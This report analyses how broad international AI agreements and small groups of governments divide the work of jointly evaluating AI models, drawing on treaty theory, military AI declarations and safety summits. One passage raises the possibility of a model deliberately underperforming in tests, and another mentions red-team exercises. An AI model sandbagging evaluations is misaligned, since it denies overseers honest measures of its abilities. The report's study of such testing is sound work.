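# Broad international AI agreements and smaller groups for joint evaluation

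## Two kinds of international arrangement, and what a joint evaluation is

Governments cooperate on artificial intelligence in two main ways. The first is through broad frameworks, which are agreements, declarations or forums open to most or all states, in which governments endorse general principles such as fairness or human control of weapons. Most of these frameworks are light-touch, meaning that they impose no binding duties, inspections or penalties. The second is through small groups of two to about a dozen chosen governments, which diplomats call minilateral. A small group can take on narrower and more technical work. In AI that work has often been testing, because governments want to know what a system can do and how it fails before they rely on it.

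Should states combine a broad agreement that requires little of its members with detailed work in smaller groups? If so, what would each part do that the other could not?

Many observers expect a mixture of both kinds. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that some AI problems call for universal membership, while others may be manageable only among a few states with common objectives or relevant AI capabilities. The World Economic Forum's *What is 'minilateralism' and why is it on the rise?* also expects a mixture, with small groups handling regional problems and reformed universal bodies handling global threats. Predicting that both kinds will exist is a weaker claim than arguing that they should be designed as a pair. The Carnegie Endowment also warns that overlapping institutions can leave gaps, duplicate work and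 let dissatisfied states choose whichever forum suits them.

### Members, depth and legal force

International agreements differ in how many states belong, how much the agreement changes what those states do, and whether it legally binds them. Discussions of these agreements tend to conflate the three properties, but each can vary without the others.

Breadth is the number of states that belong or may join, and it depends mostly on entry rules. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) separates bodies that choose members by economic status, such as the G7, from those that choose by territory, such as the African Union. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) places fifteen AI instruments on a scale from 0 (a closed club) to 1 (universal). The 2021 Recommendation on the Ethics of AI from UNESCO,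 the UN's cultural and scientific agency, scores 1. The international network of AI institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, scores 0.25. In December 2025, the network changed its name and shifted its focus to measurement and evaluation, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

Depth is harder to measure. In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) describe the ideal measure as the share of the available collective benefit that an agreement captures in one policy area. Since nobody can observe perfect cooperation, they instead use how far the agreement "requires states to depart from what they would have done in its absence". This still requires an estimate of what the states would have done. Suppose a treaty caps a tariff at 10 per cent. The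 tariff was 40 per cent when the country signed, and would have fallen to 12 per cent without the treaty. The treaty's depth is 30 percentage points against the status quo but 2 against the trend. Downs and colleagues allow either baseline and call both crude.

Their warning about compliance matters for every AI declaration. They imagine a school board member who hears equally few wrong notes at concerts in a district that cut rehearsals and in one that did not, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States can likewise choose treaties that are easy to comply with. Raustiala (2010), in *Information and International Agreements*, similarly argues that governments often negotiate shallow agreements that enshrine the status quo, which keeps violations rare. Perfect compliance with AI principles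 is therefore weak evidence that the principles changed anything.

Raustiala (2005) insists in *Form and Substance in International Agreements* that an agreement either has legal force or doesn't, whereas depth comes in degrees. The 1988 Basel Accord on bank capital has no legal force, and the committee behind it never intended it to have any, but countries implemented it. The 2002 treaty on strategic nuclear weapons legally bound the United States and Russia, but the White House described it as codifying reductions the two presidents had already announced, so it may have been rather shallow by the definition above. Raustiala adds that depth is seldom equal across members, because powerful states can shape commitments to their liking and weaker states must then adjust more.

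Readers can also easily mistake administrative structure for depth. Guey and colleagues score each instrument out of 5, with one point each for a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. UNESCO's Recommendation and the network of AI institutes both score 3, although governments use the Recommendation to state ethical principles and the network to run tests together.

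Breadth and depth together give four combinations.

| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| **Few members** | US–China understanding on humans in military decisions (November 2026) | US–UK partnership between AI institutes (April 2024) |
| **Many members** | UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of AI (2021) | EU AI Act (2024), the nearest case |

People forget the top left cell, but an agreement between only two parties can still commit them to very little. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describes an agreement that humans should take part in military decisions that use AI. He gives its scope once as "any military decisions" and once as major operations, and he mentions no way to check compliance. A 2012 Pentagon directive had already required human judgement over the use of force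 by autonomous weapons, so the agreement seems to change American policy little. The evidence for the agreement is also thin. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's account includes Xi's call for human control of the technology but no specific safety mechanism.

The American and British institutes' cooperation counts as deep only by comparison. According to Campus Technology's *U.S. and U.K. to Collaborate on AI Safety Testing Frameworks* (2024), their governments promised a common approach to safety testing, staff exchanges and at least one joint test on a publicly accessible model. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, also lists shared evaluation datasets and joint red-team exercises, in which testers deliberately try to make a model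 misbehave. The institutes were only months old and would probably not have done all this without an agreement. Still, these were pledges, and one test on a publicly accessible model is a modest commitment.

No worldwide agreement on AI is deep. UNESCO's Recommendation is the clearest example in the table. All 193 member states of the time adopted it, but each decides for itself what to do about it. The EU AI Act, in the bottom right cell, is harder to place. It contains binding rules and fines, and it obliges 27 governments to enforce a regime that most of them would probably not have built alone. But it is the law of a regional union, closed to the rest of the world, and Guey and colleagues put its breadth at only 0.33.

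Some worldwide agreements on other subjects have been deep. Under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, practically every state agreed to phase out chemicals that its industries were using, and the industrialised members paid into a fund to help the others do so. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, examined more than 200 global environmental treaties and found that specific obligations were associated with lower membership, but monitoring and enforcement clauses were not. (They define depth more broadly than this report does, and include such clauses in it.) The usual argument for starting small is that willing states can go further without reluctant ones. Gilligan (2004) gives this account of the six founders of the European Economic Community.

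### Dense common interests

In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expect the deepest cooperation on AI among "like-minded economic and national security alliances", and narrower common ground in larger groups. "Like-minded" can mean that states want the same things or that they believe the same things, and the difference matters a good deal for testing.

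States have dense common interests when their interests overlap in many areas, such as defence, intelligence, trade and equipment that must work together. These overlapping interests give a state more reason to protect its partner's information than any single interest could. A government that leaks a close ally's test data risks losing intelligence, spare parts and a place in the next joint programme, while one with no other ties to its partner risks only the testing arrangement.

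Outsiders can check for density reasonably well by looking for four signs. The first is that the governments routinely share intelligence, as the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand do in the Five Eyes partnership. The second is that their forces fly the same aircraft or use the same data links, so a fault in one country's software can affect the other. The third is an agreement on protecting each other's classified information, without which officials may have no lawful way to hand over data from a weapons test. The fourth is that the same officials deal with each other year after year, so cheating now has consequences later. No single sign is enough. Greece and Turkey both fly the F-16, but each plans for possible conflict with the other. Density can also differ by subject, since allies who pool radar data may still compete hard over whose companies sell AI.

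Countries that share values often share interests too, so it is hard to tell which holds a group together. Brookings (2021) describes seven governments that met to discuss AI policy (Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan, Singapore, the UK and the US) as linked by trade, security interests and democratic values. But shared values and shared interests don't always occur together. The World Economic Forum defines minilateral groups as those that put interests ahead of values, and its example is I2U2, a partnership of India, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and the United States. Iceland and Uruguay, by contrast, are both democracies but have hardly any military systems to test together. Guey and colleagues class the network of AI institutes as a body that selects members by shared values. How much those members will be prepared to show one another depends partly on whether they also have many interests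 in common.

### What an evaluation consists of

An AI evaluation has four parts: a set of tasks, a way of running the model, a scoring rule and a report. Suppose two governments want to test whether a chatbot's safeguards hold in languages other than English. ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* reports that Japan and the UK have run a joint test on this problem. The governments' task set might be several hundred harmful requests, translated carefully because translation errors could distort the results.

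When running the model, testers decide what standing instructions it receives, which tools it may use, and how many attempts it gets. The number of attempts alone can change the result substantially, so two laboratories could correctly publish different figures for the same model and request. If the model complies with a harmful request in 30 per cent of independent attempts, a laboratory that reports the rate per attempt could publish 30 per cent, while one that makes five attempts and counts any success could publish 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent.

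The scoring rule turns answers into numbers. Answers can be graded by people or by a judge model, an AI model that grades the model under test. Either way, somebody must decide whether a refusal followed by a useful hint counts as safe. ITU cites the Japanese–British test as an example of how countries' different thresholds for risk can affect joint work, and it lists common definitions and reproducibility among the needs of joint testing. The evaluation report must also give the model version, the settings and the uncertainty. With 100 tasks and a true success rate near one half, the standard error of each result is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points, so the difference between one institute's 48 per cent and another's 56 per cent may be due to chance.

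AI institutes mostly apply this procedure to frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available. Military testers check something narrower, whether a system meets its requirement and behaves acceptably where forces will use it. If software picks out armoured vehicles in drone footage, they must test it on more than stored images, including in smoke, in snow and with a failing radio link. They also need real operators, because a tired soldier may accept every suggestion, or ignore them all after two false alarms, and either habit changes what the person and the machine achieve together. Testers must also allow for an enemy who will set out decoys and change tactics on discovering what the software looks for. Red-teaming brings some of this into the testing of frontier models, but most of that work needs only computers, while a military tester needs land,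 aircraft, crews and often secret knowledge of enemy equipment. Allies can save money by sharing this work, but doing so may mean revealing secrets.

### How much governments share

A joint evaluation is a test in which two or more governments share the design, running, data or judging. Some of these forms of sharing require much more trust than others.

| What governments share | What a partner can then do | What the giver risks |
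|---|---|---|
| Methods only | Run its own tests in the same way | Little, though the partner learns what the giver looks for |
| Test data | Put the same tasks to its own systems | A leak: developers who train on the tasks spoil the test |
| Results | Learn how a system performed without testing it | Exposure of the system's weaknesses |
| Facilities | Use the other's test ranges or secure computers | Visitors see equipment and procedures |
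| Access to the system itself | Devise new tests and check old results | Theft of the system, or of the secrets in it |

The order is a rule of thumb, since full results for a missile-defence system are more sensitive than access to a public chatbot. The Americans and British made access easy in 2024 by planning their joint exercise around a public model. Pre-release access, which lets an outside tester examine a model before the public can use it, is a much larger step and usually needs a company's consent as well as a government's.

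With each row down the table, partners risk more and can also verify more. Exchanging only methods is the easiest kind of sharing for rivals to agree on, but it gives them the least assurance, because each government must take the others' word that they ran the test and ran it honestly.

That problem became practical in the autumn of 2026. In September the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*); "super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, 2026, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*). Nine days later, at the Asia-Pacific leaders'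 summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, EconoTimes reported. Washington was thus turning away from broad rules while offering its main rival a narrow technical exchange that covered only methods.

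## Why more members usually means shallower commitments, and when it does not

People commonly assume that an agreement with more members must require less of each one. Economists and political scientists have spent sixty years studying when this is true, and they have found several separate reasons for it. A reason that applies to cutting pollution may not apply to sharing a safety test.

### Free riding

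Olson (1965) argued in *The Logic of Collective Action* that people who share an interest will not necessarily act on it. If everyone gets a benefit whether or not they contribute, each person does best by letting the others contribute. Olson therefore argued that self-interested people in a large group will not act for their common goal unless someone coerces them or rewards each contributor separately, even if they all agree on the goal and how to reach it. Small groups may act voluntarily to some extent, but they usually do less than would be best for the group as a whole.

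Suppose ten governments could each build a test for a different danger from AI models. A test costs its builder 10 and, once published, is worth 3 to every government. (These numbers, like those in the examples below, are only illustrative.) If all ten build tests, each government pays 10 and receives 30. But a government that builds alone pays 10 and receives 3, so no government starts.

One rich member can solve the problem. If a government with a large AI industry values each test at 15, it will build one regardless of what the others do, and they will use it without paying. Olson noticed this pattern in small groups and called it the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

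Several ordinary members can also solve the problem. If four of the ten governments agree that each will build a test provided the other three do, each pays 10 and receives 12. Three would not be enough, since each would then receive only 9. The economist Thomas Schelling used k for this smallest number of participants who gain by cooperating even if everyone else stays out. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, used similar reasoning against the view that international cooperation depends on one dominant state. He showed with simple models that when a dominant power declines, states as a whole may end up better off and the gains may be shared more fairly. Gowa, in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that critics of the theory had overstated their case.

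The group of four is also stable. If one member quit, the other three would each be contributing 10 and receiving 9, so they would quit too. Knowing this, the first member stays. A group of five is not stable. Each member gains 5 (it receives 15 and contributes 10), but a member that quit would still receive 12 from the other four tests and contribute nothing. Scott Barrett argued in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that, because no world government can force states to stay in a treaty, a treaty can last only if no member wants to leave and no outsider wants to join.

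The size of such a treaty depends awkwardly on the stakes. Here is the same example with three different values for a test.

| Value of one test to each government | Members of the stable treaty | Gain to each government if all ten took part |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 9 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 2 | 50 |

Nearly everyone joins an agreement when cooperation is worth little, but hardly anyone does when it is worth a lot. Barrett reached much the same conclusion about environmental treaties. Wide membership, like perfect compliance, may therefore be a sign that an agreement requires little of its members.

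This is a problem for the columnist Moisés Naím's popular proposal that the small number of countries whose actions are needed for a real solution should agree first, then admit any other country willing to follow their rules. In the ten-government example, an outsider has little reason to join, because it already receives 12 without contributing and would be left with 5 as a member. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which members cooperate only partially, and a coalition can start small and still become large. But in that model, broad agreements are shallow and short-lived, whereas narrow ones are deep and last longer.

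### One rule for everybody

Free riding explains why states stay out of agreements. A different argument explains why agreements get weaker when reluctant states come in.

Imagine five states negotiating how strictly to test AI models before release, on a scale from 0 to 10. Without an agreement, none of them would test. The strictest levels they would accept are 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9. They want a single rule, and each member must consent to it, so the most reluctant member sets the level.

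| Members | Strictest rule that all accept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 2 | 10 |
| The four strictest | 3 | 12 |
| The three strictest | 5 | 15 |
| The two strictest | 8 | 16 |
| The strictest alone | 9 | 9 |

Adding up strictness across states is crude, but it lets one compare a weak rule for many states with a strong rule for few. By this measure, the best single group here has two members, but combining it with the broad agreement does even better. If all five states adopt the rule of 2 and the two strictest also hold each other to 8, the total is 2 + 2 + 2 + 8 + 8 = 22. Adding a middle tier that holds the third state to 5 would raise the total to 25.

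Voting would change the depth of the commitment, though perhaps not by much. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued that many organisations have good reason to start small and expand later. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, restates their argument for eleven states that vote by simple majority on one pollution limit. The vote selects the limit preferred by the median state, which is the sixth greenest if all eleven join but the third greenest if only the five greenest do. Gilligan points out that this treats a treaty too much like a law, because a state that loses the vote can refuse to sign, while a district that loses a vote in a national parliament must still obey. In the example of the five testing states, a majority vote would choose level 5, and the states willing to accept only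 2 and 3 would presumably refuse to sign.

Stricter rules also need heavier punishments. In their earlier article, Downs and colleagues model two countries that start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A threat to suspend the deal for two periods can hold both to a cut of 5 per cent. Even a threat to suspend it for ever cannot hold them to a cut of more than about 37 per cent, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. One response is to admit only states that will rarely need to break the rules, and to let those states set and enforce a higher standard. Downs and colleagues present this as a possibility, and say they "do not know" whether states must choose between solving a problem and building a community.

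The regulation of oil tankers suggests that the kind of obligation can matter more than the number of members. For over twenty years, governments tried to limit the oil that tankers discharged at sea, but nobody could watch every ship, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the legal limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to carry separate tanks for ballast water. Port officials could see whether a ship had the tanks and detain it if it did not, which cost the operator some $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. The same broad maritime body ran both regimes, so the number of members can hardly explain the difference.

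### Gilligan's reply

Gilligan objects that all these comparisons assume a uniform rule. If each of the five states instead commits to the level it is willing to accept, the total is 2 + 3 + 5 + 8 + 9 = 27, more than any arrangement above. The most reluctant state still does only 2, but its membership no longer reduces what the others commit to. As Gilligan says of a pollution treaty, a state that wants to keep polluting gains nothing when its greener neighbours pollute more.

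He makes a stronger claim with his own model, that adding a reluctant member can lead the others to do more. Each state has a preferred level of pollution for itself and would like everyone else's to be zero. Its loss is the square of the distance between its own pollution and its preferred level, plus the square of every other state's pollution. In his example, four states prefer a level of 1 and the fifth prefers 2, so without a treaty they produce 6 in total. One of the four proposes a treaty and offers each of the others just enough to make it sign.

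| | No treaty | Treaty without the fifth state | Treaty with all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution by the first four | 4 | 1.47 | 0.84 |
| Pollution by the fifth | 2 | 2 | 1.34 |
| Total | 6 | 3.47 | 2.18 |

Bringing in the dirtiest of the five states cuts its pollution by a third and also cuts the pollution of the other four. Those four benefit a good deal when the dirtiest state pollutes less, so the proposer can ask them for larger cuts in return and still have them sign.

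The history of trade fits this reasonably well. Twenty-three states, about 60 per cent of the market economies then, founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. Gilligan finds no sign that the core members kept anyone out for being too protectionist, and India was an early member despite being one of the most protectionist states in the world. Each country had its own list of tariffs, so India's high tariffs did not oblige Belgium to keep its own high. Kahler (1992), in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers*, describes this openness as an impulse to universality in postwar institutions. States always had to concede something to join, but the barriers were relatively low.

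Gilligan identifies two limits to this reply. First, his model removes free riding by requiring every invited state to agree before any treaty takes effect, but real treaties rarely need the consent of every relevant state. Without this requirement, the fifth state would rather stay outside and let the other four cut, since its loss would be 0.55 outside and 0.74 inside. Second, some agreements exist to give their members one shared rule. Countries that share a currency must share a money supply, and European governments argued over whether a hard core of countries should adopt the euro first.

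The figure of 27 also assumes that the strictest state would still be willing to accept 9 after a competitor signed up for 2. If that state's companies complained enough, it might offer 4, and the total would fall to 22, the same as the two-layer arrangement achieved with uniform rules.

Evidence from trade suggests that timing matters too. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the members of a large group want different things when they make a first agreement, which discourages deep cooperation. They expect the trade-off between breadth and depth to disappear in follow-up agreements. Bernauer and colleagues think the idea of a single trade-off is probably misleading, because an agreement can be deep in one respect and shallow in another.

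### Clubs

Outsiders can free ride only where members cannot exclude them from the benefit. In the ten-government example, everyone could use the tests because their builders published them. Governments could instead share the tests only with other members.

James Buchanan analysed goods of this kind in *An Economic Theory of Clubs* (1965). In the usual example, a swimming pool, each new member helps to pay for the pool but also makes it more crowded, so the club should grow until the saving from one more subscription no longer makes up for the crowding. Suppose several allies share a test range that costs 100 to run, and each member's use of it costs every member 4 in delays and security precautions. With n members, each bears 100/n + 4n, which is 104 for one state alone, 40 for five states and 50 for ten. The best size is the square root of 100/4, which is 5. A range that cost 400 to run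 would justify ten members, while a more secret one that still cost 100, but where each member's use cost every member 25, would justify two.

A club's members therefore have their own reasons to stop admitting people, and outsiders cannot free-ride. Outsiders may well want to join, unlike those outside Barrett's treaties.

Countries that do not cut their emissions still benefit when others do. To address this, William Nordhaus's *Climate Clubs* (2015) proposes a group of countries that cut their emissions and charge a tariff on imports from countries that do not. In his model, without penalties for outsiders, the only stable coalitions cut emissions very little. With small trade penalties, a large coalition making deep cuts becomes stable. So an agreement can be both broad and deep if countries lose enough by staying out. An AI club might similarly deny outsiders its test results, its computing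 hardware or easy access to its markets. This would put pressure on countries that depended on those things, but might have little effect on a state with its own chips and a large home market.

### How efforts combine

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that more effort from one participant does not always improve the result, although the argument so far has assumed that it does. He imagined a low-lying island where each landowner builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in wherever the wall is lowest, so extra height elsewhere is wasted. For other goods, only the largest effort counts. If several batteries fire at a missile heading for a city, one hit is enough to save the city.

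Todd Sandler and Barrett later applied these distinctions to problems between states. Carbon emissions add up, so cutting a tonne has the same effect in any country. Eradicating smallpox depended on the last country to stop transmission (Somalia, in 1977). Deflecting an asteroid would require one successful mission, no matter who launched it.

The five states can show how much this changes the comparison between broad and narrow agreements.

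| Arrangement | Levels adopted | If efforts add up | If the weakest counts | If the best counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| The two strictest alone | 0, 0, 0, 8, 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Both together | 2, 2, 2, 8, 8 | 22 | 2 | 8 |
| Each at its own level | 2, 3, 5, 8, 9 | 27 | 2 | 9 |

The case for combining a broad agreement with a small group is strongest when the outcome depends on the sum of all states' efforts. When it depends on the weakest effort, the small group achieves nothing on its own, and Gilligan's flexible treaty is no better than the weak uniform rule. Only getting the most reluctant state to do more would help, perhaps by paying it, as rich countries helped to pay for vaccination in poor ones. When the outcome depends on the best effort, the broad rule is nearly useless, and the strictest state could achieve the result alone.

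AI involves all three kinds of problem. Developing a good test method comes close to the case where only the best effort counts. If a few governments work out how to tell whether a model is deliberately underperforming in tests, and are willing to publish the method, every other government with competent staff and access to models can use it.

Each additional group can widen what the tests cover. If one group tests a model in Japanese and another tests it in Swahili, each learns something the other has not. Pooling also makes results more precise. If five governments each contribute 100 comparable tasks, the standard error in the earlier 100-task example falls from 5 percentage points to about 2.2.

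Containing a dangerous model, by contrast, can fail because of the least careful state. If ten governments hold copies of a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, good security at nine of them does little good if thieves can steal the tenth copy. But a country with no such model and no means of running one cannot let it escape, so the relevant group may be much smaller than the membership of the United Nations.

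That group can change quickly. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a hypothetical treaty in which the NATO countries and China cap the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. In the withdrawal scenario he regards as representative, a non-member that was well behind acquires enough chips for a training run at the cap. Members would then want to leave to stay ahead, so the treaty could collapse even if all of its more than thirty members had complied. Finke recommends that members give four months' notice before leaving, partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around four months.

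### The costs of coordination and secrecy

Large groups are also harder to run. If every member must deal separately with every other, n members need n(n − 1)/2 relationships. Three states need 3, ten need 45 and 193 need 18,528.

Hardly any organisation needs every pair of members to deal with each other separately, so counting pairs overstates the difficulty of adding members. A secretariat can deal with 193 members through 193 relationships. But a common agreement offers the same terms to states that find compliance easy and states that find it hard, so it gives some of them more incentive than they need, as Thompson and Verdier explain in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*. Separate agreements can suit each partner but require more negotiation. Dealings between pairs matter most where states cannot easily delegate them. Two governments that want to exchange classified test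 data may need their own agreement on protecting it, unless they belong to an alliance that already has one.

Allen and Yuen (2026) credit small, ad hoc groups with flexibility, speed and a greater sense of common purpose. These advantages matter in a field where a test can be out of date within a year. They explain why a small group might be preferable even when all the states involved want the same thing.

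For evaluation, the more serious problem with adding members is the risk of leaks. Keeping test questions secret is a weakest-link problem, since one leak spoils them for everybody. Suppose each member independently has a 1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year. The chance of at least one leak among n members is then 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent for five members and about 85 per cent for 190.

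The direction of this result is more believable than the numbers, because leaks are unlikely to be independent. If all members kept the questions in the same storage system and the only danger was a flaw in that system, the group's risk would be 1 per cent whether it had five members or 190. A spy service that has broken into one ministry may use what it finds there to enter the next, so leaks may well come in clusters. For a given risk per member, clustering makes at least one leak less likely than the formula implies.

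It is also unrealistic to assume that every member carries the same risk. If four members each have a 1 per cent risk and the fifth has a 20 per cent risk, the group's risk is about 23 per cent, compared with about 18 per cent for twenty members with a 1 per cent risk each. For a government deciding whom to admit, each candidate's security therefore matters more than the number of members. The group can also reduce the risk by sharing less. One member could hold the questions and run the test for everyone, so that the others would need to see only the scores, but they would have to trust that member to run it honestly.

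### What to expect of joint evaluation

If these arguments are right, the best group size depends on what governments are sharing. Published test methods suit a very broad group, because an extra reader is almost no burden to the authors. Secret questions, unpublished results and military test ranges suit a small club, whose members would have to weigh each newcomer's contribution against the added delay and risk. In either kind of group, the states with the most capable institutes will probably do most of the work and object to the imbalance.

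Gilligan's reply applies less well to testing than to regulation. Governments can regulate AI more or less strictly and all still benefit. But to compare test results, they need the same tasks, settings and scoring rule, which is close to the uniform rule that creates the trade-off. A large group might settle for tests that its least equipped member can run, while a small one could attempt harder ones. Alternatively, each country could test in its own way and the others could accept the result, but they would have to trust the tester.

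We cannot estimate from theory how likely a government is to leak, or how much having many shared interests reduces that risk. Publishing a method also does not guarantee that anyone will use it. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a paper on the world trade system, distinguishes what members formally agree to do from how much they actually cooperate, and the two may differ greatly.

The simple examples above also treat each state's willingness as fixed. A government that accepts level 3 today might accept level 5 after its officials have spent a year running tests beside more experienced colleagues, or after a serious accident. It might instead decide that the tests were a waste of money and drop to level 1. Only the record of real agreements and joint tests can show how often either happens.

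## What the broad frameworks on AI say and what they have changed

Governments have endorsed many broad texts on AI since 2023. Almost all are light-touch, as the theory predicts, and most mention testing. Three things indicate a text's worth better than the number of signatures: what members accept about testing, which governments declined to join, and whether anyone acted differently afterwards.

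### Military AI

The most specific military text is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the US government issued in 2023. Any state may endorse it, and it has no legal force. Endorsing states agree that they should rigorously test military AI for well-defined uses and keep testing it for as long as it is in service. If a system keeps learning after deployment, they should also monitor it to make sure that its safety features still work.

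This clause looks fairly demanding, but it required almost no change from the United States and its allies, which already had such a policy. The Pentagon had adopted nearly the same wording about defined uses and whole life cycles in its own AI principles in 2020, and NATO followed in 2021. The clause could have meant more to a state that had never written a testing policy.

*Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* counts 47 endorsing states in 2023 and 58 by the end of 2024, with neither China nor Russia among them. The endorsing states first met in March 2024 and set up three working groups, on assurance (which includes testing), accountability and oversight. These groups might have turned the clause on testing into shared procedures. But by July 2026, according to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, the United States had suspended its work on the declaration,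 despite considerable support for the project among like-minded states. The others could continue without the United States, but they would have to find the staff and money.

The Netherlands started a second process, a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Companies, academics and campaigners attend as well as governments, though the host government drafts the final text and negotiates it with other states. About 80 countries sent delegations to the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023. Around 60 governments, including those of the United States and China, endorsed a Call to Action that invited states to write national strategies for military AI. At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, a similar number endorsed a Blueprint for Action, but China did not. Its signatories committed to further discussion of protocols for testing and evaluation, but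 not to adopting any.

At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 states present reportedly signed the final text, and the United States and China declined. If those figures are right, the share of participants that signed fell from about three-quarters in The Hague to about two-fifths. It seems more likely that governments had become warier of signing anything on the subject while Washington was hostile to international AI rules than that the text required more of them. The principles reportedly covered much the same ground as before, including human responsibility, risk assessment and testing. The process has survived, and Kenya plans to host a fourth summit in April 2027. According to Just Security, the United States has not rejected REAIM as firmly as it has rejected a role for the UN.

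REAIM's hosts have never invited Russia, because of its invasion of Ukraine. Partly for that reason, many governments would like the UN to take over. The General Assembly can adopt a resolution by majority vote, so objectors cannot block it, but the resolution is only a recommendation. In December 2025, the Netherlands and South Korea used this route to obtain resolution 80/58, which called for informal exchanges on military AI. China had voted for it in October, while the United States and Russia had voted against it.

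Governments held the exchanges in Geneva on 15–17 June 2026. The United States, which had argued that letting the UN determine the future of AI would be a gross violation of national sovereignty, did not attend. Russia attended and submitted a working paper. It called REAIM "destructive" and described it as an attempt by a narrow group of countries to impose ready-made solutions on everyone else. Most of the states present wanted a new, universal UN process. Many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state may join, and several wanted it to focus on topics such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems.

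How such a group would make decisions is still unsettled. Just Security suggests that a consensus rule might make the United States and Russia more willing to take part, since either could then block an outcome it disliked. A veto might bring in two of the states whose military AI matters most, but it would also let the most reluctant member limit what the group could agree on. Russia proposed the UN Disarmament Commission, which also works by consensus, as the venue. American objections had already prevented that body from meeting formally in 2026.

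A Group of Governmental Experts discusses autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 parties also decide by consensus. In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles, one of which makes risk assessment part of designing, developing, testing and deploying a weapon. The United States, China and Russia all accepted this principle, but probably no competent weapons programme would have violated it.

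The experts were due to finish work on possible elements of an agreement in September 2026, ten years after the group's creation, and a Review Conference on 16–20 November was to decide whether to give them a new mandate. The General Assembly's disarmament committee meets in October, so states that wanted a new UN process on military AI had to either launch one before the conference's decision or wait and risk losing momentum. Just Security also warns of fatigue, because UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space already stretch the diplomats of both large and small states.

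None of the texts below is legally binding.

| Text | Support | Notable absences | What members accept about testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles on autonomous weapons (2019) | All parties to the weapons convention | States outside the convention | Risk assessment belongs in the testing cycle |
| Political Declaration (2023) | 58 states by the end of 2024 | China, Russia | Rigorous testing for defined uses, throughout service |
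| Seoul Blueprint for Action (2024) | About 60 states | China, Russia | Further discussion of testing protocols |
| UN resolution 80/58 (2025) | Most states that voted, including China | US and Russia voted against | No test procedures; three days of talks |
| A Coruña text (2026) | Reportedly 35 of 85 states present | US, China, Russia | Testing, reportedly, as one of about 20 principles |

An older treaty, a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, requires more than 170 states to determine whether any new weapon they develop or acquire would be unlawful. A government can hardly do that for an AI system without test evidence. But the protocol does not require governments to share that evidence, and the United States never ratified it.

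### Frontier models

The British government held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States, China and India, endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. According to The Logic's *Countries pledge more AI governance cooperation*, they agreed that developers should make AI safe and that governments would introduce risk-based policies, including transparency and testing, and set up a scientific network. They left each government to decide what the testing should involve.

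The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced firmer promises. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds, meaning levels of risk that would be too severe without further safeguards, in time for the next summit. China took part in the summit but did not sign. Separately, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising to publish by the next summit how they would measure severe risks and what they would do if they could not control those risks.

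In February 2025, the Paris summit produced a vaguer statement with many more signatories. The list released by the Canadian Prime Minister's Office (2025) has 58 states, the EU and the African Union Commission. The statement was largely about the public interest, digital divides and sustainable development. The signatories' comments on safety mainly recalled the work of Bletchley and Seoul, according to the French version published by the Gendarmerie nationale.

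Britain and the United States refused to sign the declaration. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* attributes both refusals to its references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. The Standard reported that a British spokesperson gave another reason, which was that the declaration did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security". If that was the real reason, Britain found the agreement too weak to be worth signing. The models in the previous section do not allow for that possibility.

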